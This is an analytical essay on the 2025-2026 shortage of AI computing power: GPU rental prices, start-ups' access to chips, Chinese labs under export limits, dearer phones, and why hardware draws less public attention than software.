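Companies that don't own chips rent them by the hour. An Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By October 2026 the rise over one year had reached 60 per cent, which implies a rent of about $2.70. Most observers had expected rents for older chips to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. Rents were still well below their earlier peak. IntuitionLabs cites another SemiAnalysis series, for a different kind of contract, that stood at $6.62 in late 2023.

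SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 sellers and buyers each month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. Other indices show different price trends. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports data from Ornn Data in which H100 rents fell about 23 per cent early in 2026, began to climb only in May, and ended 54 per cent above their January level. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a rise of 35 per cent from the same supplier's data, so the two reports may use different baselines. SemiAnalysis argues that many indices rely on advertised or short-term prices, which can lag behind prices in the contracts that cover most of the market.

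Price alone also understates the shortage. Companies that rent out chips on demand rarely change their prices, so when demand rises, their chips usually sell out before prices go up. In March, SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out. Half the providers it asked about a cluster of 64 H100s or H200s had nothing to offer. Short-term renters were therefore limited by availability, and prices rose months later. From 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

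### Start-ups in the United States and India

Longer contracts probably harmed start-ups more than higher hourly rates did. Earlier in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster for a few weeks or months. By 2026, cloud providers wanted multi-year contracts, often with up to 30 per cent paid in advance, and sometimes a guarantor. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported around mid-year that few specialised AI cloud companies still offered one-year rentals, and that some of those that did wanted full payment in advance.

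In 2025, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. The table shows roughly what such a cluster costs, assuming the same hourly rate for every length of contract.

| Length of contract | At $1.70 an hour | At $2.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| One year | $1.8 million | $2.8 million |
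| Three years | $5.4 million | $8.5 million |

The higher rent adds about 60 per cent to the cost of the run. Having to sign for a year multiplies the cost by six, because the start-up needed only two months. On a three-year contract, a 30 per cent advance payment alone is about $2.6 million, more than five times the price of those two months. Y Combinator responded by opening a cluster for its own start-ups in July 2026.

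Delays in getting computing power also held companies back. The American AI company Arcee had secured money and compute from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports waits of three to four months for GPUs in India. One investor said such a delay can set a whole engineering team back by a quarter, which does far more harm than using a chip one generation old. Indian start-ups often receive free cloud credits, so price is rarely the obstacle in the first year. The payments company Juspay had the money and wanted more GPUs, but its suppliers told it to expect a wait of three to six months.

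The Indian government offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates. This helps companies that train language models, but not every company that needs computing power. The robotics company CynLr needs its chips wired to the robot, because a signal from a distant server could arrive too late to stop an arm from hitting a wall. Its founder also estimated that running a robot the way language models run today could cost $2 million to $3 million a year, compared with $230,000 for human workers over three shifts. At that price, faster access to GPUs wouldn't make the product viable.

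Companies also struggle to forecast how much computing power they will need. They disappoint users if they buy too little and may go bankrupt if they buy too much. Some start-ups signed for more capacity than they needed, or expected customers who never came, and had to resell the excess.

### Chinese laboratories under export limits

American limits on chip exports are the closest thing to an experiment on scarce computing power. China's AI laboratories have skilled researchers and large home markets, but they can't freely buy the best chips, so they have relied partly on Nvidia's weaker H20 and on Huawei's chips.

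Estimates by Epoch AI show how much compute went into some leading models and how they scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
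| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Epoch AI labels the two American compute figures speculative and the two Chinese ones likely. If these figures are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five and a half months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. By the earlier estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed about threefold a year, they would explain a 1.7-fold saving over that time, leaving nearly sevenfold unexplained. Grok 4 used far more compute than the other models but scored below both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, so developers' choices evidently matter a great deal too.

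Measurements of the gap in time depend on what researchers compare:

- Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It counted an open model as caught up if it was not significantly worse. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.
- Since 2023, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI.
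- CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put it about two months behind. CAISI's tests included unpublished ones, and on a private software task V4 scored 44 per cent while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

The four-month figure probably understates the gap, because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks and the American companies keep some of their best models unreleased.

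Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the argument. It trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in independent rankings, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models on hacking tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

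These results are weak evidence about how much compute matters, because Chinese firms could still use restricted chips despite the export limits. In 2024 the Financial Times found that small Chinese cloud companies were renting out Nvidia A100s for less than American companies did, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. By one estimate, more than 100,000 H100s had reached China, many of them smuggled. American rules also let Chinese firms use restricted chips that stayed in the United States.

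These chips were still traded openly in 2026. In September a Chinese company was looking for 128 H200s to train a model with 300 billion weights, according to SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. In October a Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, according to SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. At eight chips per server and about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $2.20 per chip per hour, less than the $2.70 in SemiAnalysis's index. The contract terms may differ, but H100s don't seem to be much scarcer in China than elsewhere. A cluster of 128 chips is far smaller than the largest American ones, so the limits may mainly restrict the size of clusters.

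Chinese laboratories could also learn from their rivals through distillation (training on another model's answers), which gives them some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse on hacking tasks than expected from its general scores. Laboratories that are behind can also read published methods and see which research directions have worked.

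So the experiment shows that a laboratory with less compute can follow months behind the leaders. It doesn't show that anyone could lead with so little, because the followers benefited from what the leaders spent. Benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a laboratory can serve, and a lack of chips might hurt that more than it hurts training.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from China, that a shortage of chips forces engineers to be inventive. A laboratory that can't add more chips has a strong reason to look for ways to use less computing power.

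DeepSeek's cheap training of V3 is the usual example of an AI developer economising because it has to, and its successor, V4 Pro, is also economical. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and prices. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Companies that use AI also economise. Juspay does about 95 per cent of its AI-assisted coding with open models on GPUs it controls, because it estimates that buying the same work from the leading American companies could cost five or ten times as much.

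Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, since DeepSeek may accept a smaller profit. The companies with the most chips are efficient too. OpenAI has far more compute than Moonshot, but its GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task on Artificial Analysis's test suite, compared with $0.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and ranked higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Large companies also have a reason to save computing power, because the same percentage saving is worth more to them. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). A method that cut this by a tenth would have saved almost $900 million. A company that can't get enough chips can also serve more customers with the computing power it saves, so Anthropic and OpenAI were working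 under scarcity too, at a much larger scale.

Moonshot still seems to depend on scale, since its K2.6 model has a trillion weights and K3 has 2.8 trillion. Researchers with fewer chips also run fewer experiments and may miss methods that only work in large models. Hassabis's complaint about long-term research illustrates this risk at a company with plenty of money.

The most likely effect of scarce computing power is that engineers shift their effort toward getting the same results with less of it. Some of their methods then spread to everyone. It is doubtful that this produces more progress overall, and testing it would require knowing what DeepSeek would have done with OpenAI's chips.

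### Dearer phones and PCs

AI data centres also compete with ordinary devices for memory. In the spring of 2026, Heim expected this to make smartphones more expensive the following year, but the increase came sooner. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 per cent in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (3 December 2026). IDC also expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14 per cent in 2026 and to fall further in 2027.

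If both phone figures are right, buyers will spend about 11 per cent more in total on 14 per cent fewer phones. Price limits sales here, and it most affects people who buy cheap phones. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no model's price changes. For example, if a shop sells equal numbers of $150 and $600 phones, the average is $375. If it then sells half as many of the $150 phones, the average rises to $450. The price of a given model may therefore have risen by less than 29 per cent.

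The main consequence for software makers is that customers will keep old devices longer. The cycle Larus described depends on customers upgrading, so it slows when fewer people buy new devices. Developers will have to support older phones for more years, and new programs that need a lot of memory will reach fewer people.

AI features are the hardest to fit on cheap phones. A language model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which is a large part of a cheap phone's memory. A developer can run the model on a server instead, but must pay for inference every time someone uses it. The shortage raises the cost of both options, so some developers will probably leave such features out of the versions for cheaper phones.

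### Where compute was not the limit

Companies sometimes delayed or restricted models for other reasons, even while chips were short. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to its share prospectus. It also restricted an earlier model, Mythos, to selected large firms. Anthropic attributed this to the model's hacking ability, though some observers suspected a lack of compute.

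Weak demand can also slow growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third, after it had obtained much more capacity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of its models compared with rivals' and mentions claims that use also dips at that time of year. More chips would not have fixed either the quality of the models or a seasonal dip.

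Something other than computing power often limits scientific research. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

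The answers are the scientists' own estimates, and two of the organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI. But the result is plausible, because AI can suggest an experiment in seconds while a cell culture or a clinical trial takes as long as before. More compute would shorten the experimental work only in fields where a simulation can replace the experiment.

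## Whether and why hardware gets less public attention than software

Some writers on technology complain that software gets the credit for gains that better chips made possible. In 2013 Wired headlined an interview with the founders of a webcam company "Software Is Still King. Hardware Is Just Along for the Ride". Silicon Valley Watcher's *Hardware Is King, Software Is A Spoilt Brat* (2013) replied that software was getting the free ride, because programs ran faster on each new chip without programmers doing any work. It added that hardly anyone celebrated the engineers who found a way past supposedly unbeatable obstacles every two years. Fox Business' *Why Software Is Overrated* argues that software companies would "starve" without progress in chips, displays, batteries and other physical things.

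Larus's measurements support the point about the free ride, at least until 2004. But both articles are opinion pieces, and neither measures attention. Counting articles, searches or survey answers can show how much attention hardware gets, but not how much it deserves, which depends on how important it is. Hardware may also get different amounts of attention from reporters, researchers, investors and the public.

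### News coverage

In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) analysed 3,560 articles about AI that 13 popular Brazilian news outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. They used two programs to group the articles by the words in them. The table compares the groups that involve hardware with the group on new AI products.

| Topic | Articles, first program | Articles, second program |
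|---|---|---|
| New AI products and how to use them | 632 | 441 |
| Finance | 342 (including Nvidia's share price) | 178 (Nvidia's share price only) |
| Mobile phones | 131 | 109 |
| Processors and laptops | 55 | 97 |

Articles on processors and laptops made up only 1.5 to 2.7 per cent of the total. The second program counted nearly twice as many about Nvidia's share price. Many of the phone articles covered models that their makers promoted for AI functions such as photo editing, so those articles were partly about software.

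Hernandes and Corsi also counted how often names appeared. ChatGPT appeared 2,922 times, Nvidia 1,033 times and Intel 388 times. Nvidia appeared more often than Meta, Apple or Amazon, so reporters did pay attention to it. But the 20 most frequent names did not include TSMC, SK hynix or ASML, without which Nvidia could not make its best chips.

These figures probably understate hardware's share of technology news, because Hernandes and Corsi searched for "artificial intelligence" and kept only articles in which the term was prominent. This method would leave out most reports on memory prices or chip factories.

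Two other studies suggest the same but have a similar limitation. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six main narratives in English and Spanish news about data and AI between 2019 and 2024, including surveillance, technology as business, and AI versus humans. None is about hardware. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from the AI pages of ten technology outlets. After November 2022, about 45 per cent of the articles mentioned OpenAI and about 40 per cent mentioned ChatGPT.

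None of the three studies was designed to compare hardware with software, and their data end in 2024, before the memory shortage and the worst disputes over data centres. A direct comparison would require labelling every technology news article from some period as mainly about hardware, mainly about software, or both. The result would depend heavily on how researchers labelled articles about phones.

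### Researchers and historians

Hooker wrote in 2020 that machine learning researchers "mostly ignore hardware", even though it affects which of their ideas succeed. In her view, researchers had no way to influence chip design, so they treated hardware as fixed and worked around it.

She also compares the two fields' publications. The number of machine learning papers had grown exponentially over 30 years, while the number of hardware papers had stayed fairly even. This is weak evidence about attention, for several reasons:

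- Her source for hardware papers dates from 2015 and her source for machine learning from 2020, so the comparison misses any later growth in hardware research.
- Chip companies guard their methods closely, so much of their research never appears in journals.
- The number of papers shows how many people work in a field and how often they publish. A machine learning researcher could read every new hardware paper without adding to the count.

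Her remark is also less true now than it was in 2020. Mamba-3, for example, was redesigned to use a GPU's idle time. Researchers who adapt their models in this way pay close attention to the chips they have, though not necessarily to chips that might suit other ideas better.

Historians of computing have complained of the opposite bias, toward hardware. Early histories were mostly about machines and their inventors, with little about programs or the people who wrote them. This is understandable, since the first computers filled rooms and each was a notable achievement, while their programs were hard to see and often did not survive.

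### Investors

A hardware company can be worth more than a software company and still get less press. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of AI news by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, reports that Nvidia was the first company to reach a market value of $5 trillion, but that OpenAI dominated the coverage.

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, not attention. Counts of venture capital deals would be hard to interpret too. Developing a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars, while two programmers can start a software company with their own laptops, so investors could be equally interested in both and still fund many more software start-ups. Counting dollars instead of deals would favour hardware, because chips cost more to develop.

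### The public and the "invisible" machine

Borning, Friedman and Logler (2020) argue in *The 'Invisible' Materiality of Information Technology* that people overlook the physical side of computing, meaning the raw materials, energy and waste involved in making, running and discarding machines.

They offer two small tests, both about the "Internet of Things", the billions of household and industrial devices that connect to the internet. A 70-page US government report on these devices had two paragraphs on electronic waste and nothing on raw materials or energy. Of the top ten results of an internet search for the term, only two discussed any downside of this kind, and those two mentioned benefits five to ten times as often. The tests cover one technology and measure attention to environmental costs, so a report that described sensors and processors at length could still fail both.

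By 2026 their description no longer fitted the United States well. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 American adults how much they had heard or read about data centres. A quarter answered "a lot", half "a little" and a quarter "nothing at all". In Pew's summer survey, only 12 per cent had not heard of them (*Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, 2026). If the two questions are comparable, the share who had heard nothing fell by half in about seven months.

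Opinions of data centres also became more negative. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent between January and August, and the share who thought them bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent. In the November elections, people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted on limits or bans on data centres. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, notes that many people were still unsure what to think.

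*There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Boston 25 News) reports a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. About 30 per cent were as concerned about air travel or meat production.

Public attention to data centres is more about buildings, electricity and water than about chips. Someone can oppose a data centre without knowing what a GPU is, or that a shortage of GPUs limits what AI companies can do. This attention is therefore weak evidence that people understand hardware's role in software.

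### Moore's law is more famous than any algorithm

Some complain that software takes the credit, but Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore’s Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* makes the opposite complaint. It observes that "everybody loves to talk about Moore's law" and asks why people overlook the gains from better algorithms, which may be larger. Few people outside the field have heard of the methods behind the huge gains in mixed-integer solvers, whereas Moore's law is a common shorthand for progress in computing.

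When the press does cover algorithms, it can exaggerate their importance. VentureBeat, reporting on Sherry and Thompson's study, claimed that algorithms are "substantially more important than hardware" for very large problems. But in the study, most families of algorithms improved more slowly than hardware even on problems of that size.

The divide in public attention may be between products and the work that improves them, rather than between hardware and software. Phones, apps and chatbots get a lot of attention, as do the share prices of famous companies, but manufacturing processes and algorithms get little. This would explain why writers on chips and writers on algorithms might both feel overlooked.

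### Five explanations and how to test them

**Layers of software hide the machine.** Borning and colleagues point out that computer scientists deliberately set the physical machine aside. High-level languages manage memory for the programmer, and theorists prove results that hold for any computer. If this causes the neglect of hardware, people who work beneath these layers should pay more attention to it, and they do. Borning and colleagues name robotics, computer architecture and the companies that run large data centres, which watch their energy use closely. Programmers also think about hardware when a program runs out of memory. The explanation therefore works well for programmers and the researchers Hooker describes, but it can't explain why reporters and their readers neglect hardware, since most of them never see the code either.

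The term "cloud computing" probably does little to keep the public from noticing hardware. Borning and colleagues blame the term for hiding it, because "cloud" suggests something weightless, and it was used in marketing as early as 1996. But awareness of data centres rose sharply in 2026, while companies were still using the term.

**Steady improvement goes unnoticed.** People stop noticing what works reliably, and for decades chips got better on schedule. If this explains the lack of attention, attention should rise when the improvement stops or prices go up, as phone prices did in 2026. One difficulty is that Moore's law became famous for its regularity. The explanation may still hold for the individual advances that kept the law going, which few people could name.

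**Most users rarely see the hardware behind the products they use.** Most people have never been inside a data centre, and phones are sealed. Many services are also free, and Borning and colleagues note that nobody pays per search or stored email, so users get no signal that their habits take up machines. One way to test whether visibility to the public matters is to compare component makers that sell to the public with those that don't. Gamers buy Nvidia's graphics cards and Intel advertises its processors to laptop buyers, and both companies were among the 20 most frequent names in Brazilian AI news, unlike TSMC and SK hynix. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia owed much of its coverage to its share price.

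A second test of this explanation is whether users become more interested in hardware when they get a signal about it. Subscribers who reached Anthropic's tighter limits in March 2026 learned that computing power was scarce when the company told them it had to manage demand. Researchers could check whether searches for terms such as "compute" or "GPU" rose that week.

**Chip companies are secretive and sell to other companies.** Secrecy probably explains the shortage of hardware papers better than the shortage of hardware news. Hooker writes that leaked designs can ruin a chip company, which leads to a closed research culture. Some data-centre operators have also persuaded local governments to sign agreements that keep their water and electricity use secret. But OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models, and it still dominates AI news. Openness doesn't guarantee attention either,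 since universities and other public or non-profit institutions produced the vast majority of algorithmic improvements, according to Stack Overflow, and anyone can read about them.

**A software release is easier to report than an improvement in chip yield because it happens on a particular day.** Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A factory that raises its yield from 60 to 80 per cent over a year makes a third more usable chips from the same silicon, but there is no single day for a reporter to announce it. A new chatbot has a launch date, a press release and a website that readers can try.

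This has the strongest evidence of the five. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of AI articles in six British news outlets focused on new products, announcements and initiatives. The ten technology outlets in the 2025 study published about 155 AI articles a month from 2016 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and more than 400 a month afterwards. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found the same jump in general news, and coverage on five Indian websites grew roughly tenfold.

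In Brazil, coverage peaked at 53 articles on the day Google launched its Bard chatbot there, compared with a daily average of about 15. Hernandes and Corsi found that coverage of most topics rose and fell with such events. They link the pattern partly to overworked reporters, who rely on material from companies' public relations departments.

If events drive public attention, hardware should get attention when it has events of its own, and it does. Another of the four busiest days in Brazil followed a $277 billion rise in Nvidia's market value. Software without events should also be obscure, which fits the complaint about algorithms. Hooker mentions an older example of hardware benefiting from an event. Companies paid for special chess computers when they would not pay for other specialised machines, because beating a human champion in public brought prestige.

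Product launches may deserve the coverage they get. ChatGPT let millions of people use a language model for the first time, which was important in itself, and news outlets may have been responding to that.

### Whether shortage draws more attention than importance

Chips were as essential to cars in 2019 as in 2021, but they became a regular news story only in 2021, when carmakers ran short of them. The press covered the shortage so thoroughly that *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry* (2022) could identify its causes and effects from 209 news articles.

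*Tracking the Semiconductor Sector* (Hsu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2023) built an index of chip news from a database covering more than 100 languages. The index first rose clearly in 2019, when the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist. It was high during the pandemic shortages and fell in 2023 as supply recovered and US-China relations improved. By then chips were becoming more important, since the world's stock of AI compute was growing about 3.3-fold a year.

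This is weaker evidence than it seems that trouble attracts attention and importance doesn't, because the index combines the amount of news with how negative it is, and good news lowers it. If reporters wrote twice as many articles about chips in 2023 and most of them praised Nvidia, the index could still have fallen. Counting the articles in the same database, regardless of tone, would settle the question.

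Hsu and colleagues also found that Google search interest in semiconductors was highest in American states where companies design chips or build factories, such as California, Oregon, Texas and Arizona. So people also pay attention to hardware when their jobs depend on it, whether or not it is scarce.

Data centres are another exception, because Americans are complaining about having too many of them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to *What America’s fight over AI infrastructure is really about* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times. According to the same piece, most Americans would have struggled a year earlier to explain what a "hyperscale data centre" was.

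Data centres had been growing long before that. Their electricity use in the United States rose about 70 per cent, from 108 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 183 in 2024, without a comparable public reaction. Living near them doesn't seem to explain the change either. Pew Research Center found that 87 per cent of existing data centres are in urban areas, yet the share of adults who had not heard of them was 14 per cent in both urban and rural areas. People who lived near one also held much the same views as people who didn't.

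Rising bills and election campaigns are likelier causes. Among Americans who said their home energy costs had gone up, about two-thirds thought data centres were at least a minor reason, though even more blamed utility companies' profits. This gave politicians a reason to keep the subject in the news. TechRadar's *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026) reports a count by Media Matters, a non-profit media watchdog, of claims in favour of data centres on Fox News. The channel broadcast 39 in the two weeks before Republican strategists warned technology companies that the issue was costing Republicans votes, and 203 in the two weeks after, although the data centres themselves had not changed.

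Shortages, large profits, higher bills and political conflict all draw public attention to hardware. Shortages may be the most sensible reason to pay attention. During a shortage, the supply of chips limits how much software anyone can use, so a reader who wants to know what will happen next has good reason to follow news about memory factories. If chips are plentiful, more of them would change little, and people can reasonably concentrate on what the software does.

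The coming years should provide a better test. Memory was in surplus in 2023 and scarce in 2026, and manufacturers are building new factories. By the time those factories open, data centres will be using far more memory. If reporters lose interest anyway, they were interested in the shortage.
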